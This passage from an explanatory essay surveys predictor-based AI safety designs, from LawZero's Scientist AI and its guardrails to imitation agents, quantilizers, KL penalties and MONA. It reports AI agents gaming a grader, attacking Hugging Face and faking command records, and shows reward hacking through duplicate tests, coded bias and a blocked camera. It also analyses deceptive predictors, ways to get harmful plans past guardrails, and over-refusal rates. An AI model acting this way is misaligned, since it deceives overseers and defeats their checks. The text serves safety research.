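It is also unclear whether the Scientist AI could compete with models trained by reward. In principle it could match an ordinary base model, because its rewritten data contain the original text and more. A user could still get a next-word forecast by asking for the probability of statements such as "the source's next word is 'chocolate'". But nobody has shown that its training works as well in practice, and the strongest current systems get much of their ability from the reward training that LawZero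 wants to avoid.

### Can anyone rewrite the data?

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting but don't provide a finished method. There is so much text that a program would have to do most of it, and the program's mistakes would enter the data as facts. They recommend treating doubtful records as claims and having the predictor give less certain answers where the data may be wrong.

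LawZero's examples show how hard it can be to decide what counts as a fact. Its rule allows only measurements, program outputs and proven results. Yet LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, though no single measurement shows this. If the rule were applied strictly, the statement would count only as a claim that many scientists have made, and the model would have to infer that it is true. A looser rule would let people's judgments into the data as facts, but a very strict one would leave few facts outside mathematics and measurement.

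If the training data contains few facts about history or politics, the model might not learn to use factual statements properly in those areas, because almost everything it sees there would be a claim. Bengio and colleagues answer that it would still get practice, because it is trained to estimate whether each claim is true. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. Rewriting a moral claim as "this person said that torture is wrong" avoids that dispute, because the rewritten statement is true or false on any view. As a result, the safety case doesn't include a guarantee that the model will answer moral questions correctly.

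The rewriting may also keep the predictor from following instructions that appear in its data, because words like "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system as a record that someone wrote them. Someone could still attack the program that does the rewriting.

### Could training still favor dangerous predictors?

The assumption that C_bad is small is the hardest to defend. If planning helps a network predict, training may make planners much more common than they are among equally accurate networks drawn at random. Some of these planners might have goals beyond prediction. Training would then make dangerous predictors far more common without ever rewarding a prediction for its consequences.

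Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to misjudge many questions about harm in a coordinated way, and that the loss must give these questions some weight. But the penalty could be extremely small. If a hidden agent lied on 10,000 out of a trillion equally weighted questions, its lies would affect one question in 100 million, so it could easily fall into the same loss band as an honest predictor. Whether training produces such an agent would then depend on how many were in the band to begin with and whether training favors them, which is what R_shell and C_bad measure.

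The design makes deception somewhat harder. The predictor has no memory between questions, so it can't track a plan internally. It could still follow a fixed policy of underrating certain risks, which needs no memory.

A deceptive agent would also benefit from being able to tell training from deployment. An experiment described on LawZero's research page suggests one way it might do so. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a chosen sentence. They either switched off some of it, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. This shows that a model may have evidence about its situation beyond the text it reads, though not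 that any model uses such evidence to deceive.

### The evidence so far

In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues propose several experiments but report none with a trained Scientist AI. Researchers could test whether a model treats "X is true" and "someone said X" differently, and whether its answers stay the same when the question is rephrased or translated. They could also search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because the search might have missed them and a random network almost never predicts well enough to be a useful sample. To test C_bad, researchers could check whether anything that training responds to also predicts which models are dangerous.

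A cheaper experiment would further train an existing language model on rewritten data. This could show whether the method improves honesty or reasoning, but it would be a weaker test of whether the method keeps goals out of the model, because the model would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train the real system from scratch.

Bengio has grown more confident. In January 2026, he said he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals (Fortune, 2026). He based that judgment on his theoretical work, and the published evidence doesn't yet support that much confidence.

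LawZero now has more money to test the idea. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In July 2026, it had about 40 employees and had not decided what its product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). That month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA would donate computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). LawZero will use the money for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

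LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, and intends the Scientist AI to serve first as a guardrail for other companies' models. A successful demonstration would be good evidence that developers can build the system and that it makes useful predictions, but much weaker evidence that the predictor has no goals. A deceptive predictor that gave false answers only in rare, critical cases would probably pass too.

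## Can a predictor be used only to block harmful actions?

A guardrail uses the predictor to check actions that another system proposes. Ordinary program code blocks an action if its predicted chance of causing a specified harm is above a threshold.

*AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor could estimate the chances that the patch will repair a flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The guardrail would then compare these estimates with limits people had set in advance. A hospital, for instance, might accept at most a 1% chance that a patch to its servers will interrupt service.

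### Acting compared with doing nothing

Some harms may happen whatever the agent does. In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore have the guardrail compare two forecasts: the probability of harm if the system acts, p, and the probability if it abstains, p₀. The guardrail computes the change in log-odds,

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

and refuses if the change reaches the threshold.

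Suppose the hospital's service has a 0.1% chance of failing tonight without the patch and a 0.3% chance with it. The log-odds of failure rise by 1.10, so a threshold of 0.69, which lets the odds double, blocks the patch. If the patch instead raised the chance of failure from 50% to 60%, the log-odds would rise by 0.41 and the patch would be allowed, although it adds fifty times as many percentage points. This threshold can block a small increase in the risk of a rare disaster yet allow a much larger increase when the risk is already high, so a designer might want to limit the increase in probability as well.

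Small increases can also add up. If 100 actions each raise the log-odds by 0.05 and the effects simply add, the odds of harm grow about 148-fold, which turns a risk of one in 10,000 into one of about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the whole series of actions. To enforce it, designers would have to work out how the separate changes combine. They might then give the system a risk budget, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details to later work.

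### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers several theories that all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts into a single probability can hide a correct prediction of harm, because the other theories can outweigh it. The paper's cautious rule allows an action only if the chance of harm is below the limit under every theory that is still plausible.

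For the hospital's patch, the theories might be:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| The patch changes only the faulty code | 70% | 0.1% |
| It also restarts a server | 25% | 0.5% |
| It conflicts with an old database | 5% | 15% |

The average is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 15% = 0.945%. This is just under the hospital's limit, so a guardrail using the average would allow the patch. The cautious rule blocks it because one plausible theory gives a 15% chance of an interruption.

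The rule ranks theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α at 0.01, the database theory needs a probability of at least 1% to count as plausible, and it has 5%.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories,

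for every action at every step. The condition is that α must be smaller than δ times the probability that the true theory had before any evidence came in. If the three theories started out equally likely, an α of 0.01 gives a guarantee that holds with at least 97% probability.

The proof uses the fact that evidence has at most a δ chance of ever lowering the true theory's probability below δ times its starting value. If this doesn't happen, the true theory's probability stays above α, so the theory stays on the list. The most pessimistic theory on the list then predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

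The guarantee can require excessive caution when there are many theories. If the true theory starts as one of a million equally likely candidates, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below one in 20 million. The list can then include very improbable theories, and any one of them can be enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues describe this excessive caution as an open problem. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and finding the plausible theories is much harder than estimating an average.

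The cautious rule was tested in a simulated game. In each of 10,000 rounds, a player had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options, and learned from the payouts how good the options were. A payout above a certain level caused an explosion that killed the player and ended the round. When α was near zero, the rule blocked almost every choice, so players rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it blocked few choices and players often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as a rule based on the average, so it had no clear advantage in this game over averaging with a strict threshold, which led to no deaths at all.

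Even a guardrail with access to the true theory let many players die when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk of an explosion. These risks accumulate, so 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The cautious rule may be more valuable against sensor tampering. In the diamond vault, one theory could define harm as the loss of the diamond, and another as a record of its loss. Both fit the evidence equally well as long as the records are correct, so more data of this kind won't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the cautious rule very probably keeps both and refuses an action if either predicts harm. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could stop the first attempt without anyone having to find out which theory is right. This protection may not last after a failure, since a false record would count as evidence for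 the theory about records.

### Repeated proposals

Using a predictor to block actions is safer than using it to choose them, as long as nothing selects for the predictor's mistakes. Unlike the vault's planner, a guardrail checks only the actions the agent happens to propose. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail passes 1% of the harmful ones, one proposal in 100,000 does harm.

This advantage disappears if the agent keeps trying. If 1% of harmful proposals pass, 100 independent tries give a 63% chance that at least one does, and 300 tries give a 95% chance. Searching for plans that pass again selects for the predictor's errors, so the optimizer's curse applies to estimates of harm as much as to estimates of success. Developers could start such a search unintentionally by training an agent with the guardrail in place and rewarding it for finished tasks, because training would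 reinforce whatever plans get past it. The 2024 paper lists this as another open problem.

In practice, an agent's attempts to get a harmful plan past the predictor are rarely independent. If the predictor misses one kind of danger and detects all others, rewording a plan whose danger it detects won't help the agent. But an agent that learns from each refusal can succeed much more often than one that guesses.

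*AI Safety* describes a case in which agents looked for a checker's weaknesses. In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking challenges, and the agents found a way to calculate the answers without doing the required work. They believed an automated grader would inspect their activity records and reject such answers, but it checked only whether the answer was correct. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the grader worked. They also developed ways to make a record show one command when they had run another.

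One defence is to limit how many times the agent can try. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the riskier commands of Claude Code, a coding agent. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. If each harmful command had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 3% in three tries and 18% in twenty. The classifier also gives the agent a reason for each refusal and tells it to look for a safer approach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar instruction for its coding agent. Reasons help a well-meaning agent correct its plan, but they would also help a hostile agent find harmful commands that the classifier allows.

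### What people have to supply

People have to choose the definition of harm that a guardrail uses. If they list only injury and death, the guardrail will let through a plan to give everyone a euphoria drug. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice very difficult. They say a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think a guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

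*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier plan for the Scientist AI, proposes to handle vague definitions by considering several interpretations. If people tell the guardrail to protect patients' privacy, for instance, it would estimate the chance that an action violates at least one reasonable interpretation of privacy. This applies the cautious rule to interpretations, and it also produces more refusals as their number grows.

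Refusing an action helps only if something safe happens next. If the guardrail refuses the patch, the hospital keeps a flaw that attackers could use, and if it refuses every steering command, a car keeps moving. The 2026 analysis assumes that withholding is the conservative choice, which is reasonable for a chatbot's answer but not for these actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests switching to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds. *AI Safety* adds the options of further checks, a revised plan or a human decision. Somebody has to prepare the fallback for each use in advance, and a human decision is likely to come too late if the car will crash in two seconds.

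People must also decide how many needless refusals to accept. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail refuses 90% of harmful proposals and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million proposals, it will correctly refuse 900 and needlessly refuse 9,990, so about 11 in 12 refusals are mistakes. Users may respond by switching the guardrail off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

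False alarms can keep an agent from completing safe tasks even when nobody switches the guardrail off. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent of the kind used to control robots completed 62% of its safe tasks without a guardrail. It completed 45% with a guardrail that checked its detailed plans and raised false alarms 27% of the time. Giving the guardrail the agent's camera image as well cut false alarms to 18% and raised completion to 51%. But the image also made signs of danger less prominent in the guardrail's input, which helped some attacks get through.

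For some policies, no guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail can do both only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will run forever. If a policy forbids programs that run forever, a guardrail that blocks all of them must also block infinitely many programs that would eventually stop. The proof doesn't establish how often a guardrail would make mistakes in practice.

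### Must the guardrail be as capable as the agent?

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They proved a related result for filters that inspect the model's answers, which in some settings fail even if they have more computing power than the model.

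The models in these proofs behave in contrived ways, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show that ordinary models will get past ordinary filters. They do rule out a general guarantee that a filter that uses little compute will work on every system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* already requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

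Ball and colleagues doubt that this requirement makes the proposal viable. They see no clear reason to use the untrusted system if the guardrail is as capable and costs about as much to run.

Judging a plan and inventing one are different abilities. A predictor might estimate quite accurately whether a patch will crash a server without being able to write the patch, just as an editor can spot a plot hole without being able to write the novel. Agents trained by reward are still better at solving problems, so combining one with a predictor could be more useful than the predictor alone and safer than the agent alone.

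This reply works best when recognising the harm is easier than inventing the plan. It is weaker for a long plan whose danger depends on many small effects, because judging such a plan may be harder than inventing it. Ball and colleagues have the same situation in mind for filters on answers, since a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to see.

There is also a practical reason to use a predictor this way. Companies already use agents they can't fully trust, and in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, a podcast host, Bengio said that a predictor could first improve the guardrails around these agents. Bengio's longer-term plan is to build an agent from the predictor itself, by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. This plan is consistent with much of what Ball and colleagues argue. The agent would again choose actions by their predicted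 outcomes, so something else would have to keep it from searching for the predictor's errors.

### Measured error rates

Several groups have measured how well existing language models judge proposed actions. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. It mostly judges whether the user authorised a risky action, rather than how likely the action is to do harm.

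In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions, 52 "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. In August, Anthropic published a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's requests for approval.

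*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of a second agent for the same job. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) gives that agent's error rates, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the error rates from the test by Ji and colleagues.

| Judge and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
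|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's classifier, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | — |
| Claude Code's classifier, unclear permissions | 81% | 20% |
| Claude Code's classifier, commands from the August study | 11% | — |
| Human testers, the same commands | 86% | — |
| OpenAI's reviewing agent, overeager actions | 9.7% | — |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. At 17%, three independent tries would get at least one dangerous command through 43% of the time. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

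The test by Ji and colleagues concentrated on this kind of confusion, which explains much of the difference between 17% and 81%. Another part of the difference arises because Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier. Among the kinds of actions the classifier does review, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the others. The test shows how badly the classifier can perform when instructions are unclear, and its results shouldn't be read as typical error rates.

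Human testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. However, the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

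Deliberate attacks are the better test of a guardrail against a hostile agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests it had learned more than the particular examples.

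Results for other guardrails depend a lot on how developers use the underlying model. *OSGuard* (2026) tested models on single actions by agents that operate a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled 57% of one set of explicitly unsafe actions with a simple prompt, but only 35% as part of an existing guardrail called DeAction. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 575 errors by its own guardrail. The false alarms came mostly from flagging sensitive tools too readily, even when the user had authorised them. To catch many of the unsafe actions it missed, the guardrail would have had to connect the user's intention with the effects of several steps.

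Forecasting the consequences should help with such cases. *SafePred* (2026) found that a guardrail that predicts future states recognises long-term risks better than one that only reacts to the current action, although it still fails when its reasoning or safety policy is poor. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that the forecasts could be unreliable and that agents didn't always act on the reliable ones. Enforcing a threshold in program code should solve the second problem, but it wouldn't improve the forecasts.

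These tests mostly count right and wrong verdicts. A guardrail with a threshold also needs accurate probabilities, including very small ones if the harm is severe. Nobody can check its forecasts for the actions it refuses, because nobody carries those actions out. People can check its forecasts for the actions it approves, but to show with 95% confidence that those actions cause harm less than once in a million times, they would have to observe about three million of them without any harm.

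## Can an agent be built by predicting what a trusted person would do?

A guardrail can only check actions that another system proposes. A predictor can also supply the actions itself if its operators have it predict what a trusted person would do next and then carry out that action. An agent built this way, called an imitation agent, doesn't search for a plan with a high score.

Developers first train a predictor on records of what the person saw and did. The agent gives the predictor the history so far, draws an action from

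P(next action | past actions, past observations),

carries it out, adds the result to the history and repeats. If a trusted engineer would test a patch on a spare server 90% of the time and install it directly 10% of the time, the agent does the same. Unlike a user who reads predicted human work, it acts before anyone has looked at the prediction.

### Why a good imitator might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitation agent would probably not cause human extinction. No person has gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An agent that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a bad imitator. Since training pushes the agent to be indistinguishable from a person, anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain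 in detail how the training goes wrong.

This argument is stronger about extinction than about control. Hardly anyone wants everyone dead. But nobody has had the chance to take over the world with the abilities of an advanced AI, so the records can't show what people would do with that chance, and some would probably take it. An imitation agent could abuse power in the ways people do, so it matters a lot whom the developers choose to imitate.

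Cohen and Hutter also answer several arguments that something inside the predictor could take over. Yudkowsky argues that a good predictor needs a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize the world's computers to make better predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part only needs to model how its choices affect the calculation until the prediction is made. Modeling effects on the outside world would take extra machinery, and nothing in the part's experience would support such a model, because engineers build computers so that a calculation changes nothing outside until it produces an output. This is a good reply if the part aims only at the next prediction. It doesn't cover a hidden agent that predicts well so that people will deploy it, which Cohen and Hutter treat as a separate argument and also reject.

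They give a similar answer to the worry that a predictor might treat its data as the output of a simulator. The simulator would have to pick our world out of all the worlds it could simulate. A hypothesis that describes our world directly needs the same information but not the simulator, so it is simpler and a predictor should give it more weight.

### Small errors over many steps

Real imitators make mistakes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a single mistake can lead to completely different events. If an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something the person never would, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. The mistake may also put it in a situation the person would never have got into. Records of what the person did then offer little guidance, so further mistakes become more likely.

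Their remedy is an agent that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps every model of the person that is still plausible, by the same test as the cautious guardrail rule, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose two models of the engineer are plausible:

| Action | First model | Second model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 70% | 50% | 50% |
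| Install the patch | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete the logs | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | — | — | 20% |

The agent never deletes the logs, because one plausible model gives a zero probability that the engineer would. The lowest probabilities for each action add up to 80%, so the agent asks the engineer the other 20% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability with this agent also has an upper limit. The rate at which the agent asks for help falls toward zero over time. As with the guardrail rule, the true model has to be among the candidates, and nobody yet knows how to run the method on a realistic problem.

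### Actions as evidence

An imitation agent can also go wrong even when its predictor is perfectly accurate about the person. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had been told.

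A predictor trained on these records gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and predicts a prize with certainty once the expert has opened a box. Both predictions are right for the expert. If an agent uses the predictor to choose a box, it picks one at random. The predictor treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

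Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and it could do damage on the hospital's servers. Suppose the engineer deletes an old database only after checking that it has a backup, but the records show only the deletions. The agent will sometimes delete a database without checking, and its predictor will then infer from the deletion that a backup exists.

The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, written do(a). The predictor then updates on what an action causes, but not on what the same action would have revealed about the expert's knowledge. For the boxes,

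P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

If the agent then sees a frog, it can correctly infer that the prize is in the other box. Ortega and colleagues report that an agent that learns this way will come to act like the expert under broad conditions. But the method requires knowing which variables cause which, and it only corrects what the agent infers after acting, so the agent would still delete the first database without checking. A more direct solution is to record what the person knew and give the agent the same information, which prevents the delusion.

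### Actions that go with success

An imitation agent is roughly as good at a task as the person it imitates. Success-conditioning is meant to improve the agent by predicting which actions the person took, given that the task went well, but it can make the agent worse.

Suppose a person can take a sure $10 or a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays $5 on average. In the records, people choose each option half the time.

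| What the predictor is told | Chance that it predicts the gamble | Average real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $7.50 |
| The payoff was at least $10 | 4.8% | $9.76 |
| The payoff was $100 | 100% | $5.00 |

Only gamblers win $100, so a predictor conditioned on a $100 payoff always predicts the gamble. That prediction is correct for past winners, but the agent's own gamble will still pay off only one time in 20, because conditioning on a win doesn't change the odds. The mildest condition does better here because it mostly excludes people who gambled and lost.

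To choose well, the agent has to compare the average payoff each option causes, which is $10 for the sure option and $5 for the gamble. The agent may not be able to learn these averages from the records. If everyone who gambled had seen the winning number in advance, every recorded gamble would have paid $100. Ortega and colleagues argue more generally that setting a goal is an action by the agent, so the predictor shouldn't treat it as evidence about hidden facts.

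Conditioning on success can also bring back sensor tampering. If the predictor's only evidence of success is a number on a screen, a very high number suggests that somebody tampered with the screen, so the predictor may well predict tampering.

### The best fraction of human actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer way to do better than the average person. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by expected value. It then picks at random from the best fraction q, weighting each action by how likely the person is to take it.

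This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person. If P(a) is the person's probability of taking action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's and h(a) is the harm the action does, then

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × h(a),

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be with the person. Suppose one in a million of the plans a person would try for the diamond vault tampers with the camera. A quantilizer with q at 1% picks a tampering plan at most one time in 10,000, even if tampering plans get the highest scores. A planner that searched 10 million such plans would almost always pick one.

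The guarantee weakens over a series of choices. If the agent makes ten choices in a row with q at 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans and choosing once would keep the factor at ten, but would limit the agent to plans that a person had some chance of following from beginning to end. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

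*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that q would be hard for users to choose. Lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, possibly until the agent suddenly fails. The paper also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it builds or modifies another agent. MIRI answered a similar worry by arguing that it would be strange for a person to hand a task to a maximizer, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. This argument was more convincing in 2015 than it is now, because people now routinely give tasks to agents trained by reward.

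### A penalty for departing from the predictor

Developers of language models use a looser limit. They train the model on a reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(Q(a)/P(a)) over the trained model's actions, where Q(a) is the trained model's probability of action a and P(a) is now the base model's.

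If the base model would do something with probability p, an agent that always does it has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the base model. A limit of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore lets an agent always do something the base model would do only about once in 22,000 tries.

This protection is much weaker than a quantilizer's. Choosing from the best 1% of plans gives a divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But an agent that maximizes its average score within that same limit will tamper with the vault's camera 38% of the time. The limit applies only to the average departure, so the agent can use all of it on one rare kind of plan.

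In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a further problem that arises because the base model only approximates the trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a tiny probability. By the usual training measure, the base model is still an excellent imitation. An agent that copies the base model exactly, including that tiny probability, has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the person.

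Their main theorem shows how cheaply an agent could exploit this. Consider two hypotheses about the person:

- They will go on behaving as usual.
- They will behave as usual until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever gets the most reward.

Both hypotheses fit the records perfectly, because the event isn't in them. So a careful Bayesian predictor can't rule out the second hypothesis, and its only reason to consider it less likely is that it takes longer to describe. If the extra description takes 30 bits, the second hypothesis is at least about one billionth as probable as the first. The agent can then wait for the event and switch to seeking reward, and its total divergence will be about 21 nats however long it keeps seeking reward.

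More training data hardly helps, because new events that are easy to describe keep happening. Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of the shortest description of a new event still to come grows extremely slowly as the records get longer. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher, the base model played the student, and the agent earned more reward when a second program rated the student's replies as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit of 20 nats on its divergence from the base model over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too and repeatedly earned the neutral score. Nearly all of the divergence came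 in the first few turns, because once both sides were silent the base model predicted more silence. When another model compared transcripts, it rated the base model's above the agent's 89% of the time.

A silent teacher is unhelpful but not dangerous. The experiment shows that an agent can stay close to a predictor and still behave in a simple way that a real teacher almost never would. It doesn't show that dangerous plans are simple, and the theorem concerns an idealised predictor. Cohen and colleagues would replace the base model with the imitator that asks for help. If the true model of the person is on the imitator's list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a limit on departing from the imitator is at least as strict as a limit on departing from the person. This again depends on a method that nobody can run yet.

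### Approval before the outcome

Developers could also keep an agent's actions close to what a trusted person would approve of, rather than what the person would do. The person rates each action before anyone sees its result, or a predictor forecasts that rating. If a plan puts a screen in front of the vault's camera, a person rating the plan beforehand has no footage to judge it by, and will probably see no good reason for the screen.

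Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in their paper *MONA*. Ordinary reward training gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now and benefit from it afterwards. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) gives an action credit only for its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. Setting up a trick then gets no credit unless the overseer already approves of the first step.

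In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and earned most of its reward when the program passed those tests. After about 500 training steps with ordinary rewards, the model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

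A second experiment used loan applications. The model first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. By design, nationality always indicated the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

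The ordinary model scored higher than 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh applicants with identical finances, and to base its decisions on that tone. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

The third experiment was a small grid game in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box unless the agent has blocked the camera's view with another box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from DeepMind's published data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games. The agent trained with MONA never did this, and it did what the designers intended in 99.9% of games.

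The researchers computed that approval from the intended behaviour, so it was what a perfect overseer would give. When Heath replaced it with a learned model of approval, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Most of its failures were probably due to too little training, because Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

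The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and the approval was the score of the copy's decision. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same failure, because traders might foresee that a trick will score well without telling the overseer about it. A powerful predictor would also cause this failure if developers had it forecast the final score, so it has to forecast what the overseer would think of the action before the outcome is known.

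An overseer can also be wrong about the future. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asks Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers, about an objection by Richard Ngo. An AI writing a book might choose an opening paragraph that makes the overseer imagine a bestseller, when the finished book would be propaganda. Lindner accepts that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, but he expects such cheating to be easier to catch because an agent has fewer ways to trick people in one step.

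Filan also suspected that MONA had worked on the programming task because the model rating the tests happened to score thorough ones highly. Lindner agreed that this was probably the main reason, and said the team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness. He considers the rater realistic, since a person would find ten identical tests odd. His argument is plausible for a trick this crude, but a more capable model might find a first step that looks normal.

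### Tools and agents

All these methods give up some performance for safety, and people have long disagreed about whether users would accept that trade. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a powerful AI could be a tool, like a map program that calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that this works for maps because travel time is a simple measure of what drivers want, but that a tool for harder problems would have to identify which of a plan's many consequences people care about. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen added that agents would outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for a person at every step, and because choosing their own data, experiments and calculations would make them more intelligent.

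Branwen's prediction has held up well. The strongest systems are now trained with rewards, and companies let them act on their own. Even in forecasting, the most natural job for a tool, the leading systems run their own searches.

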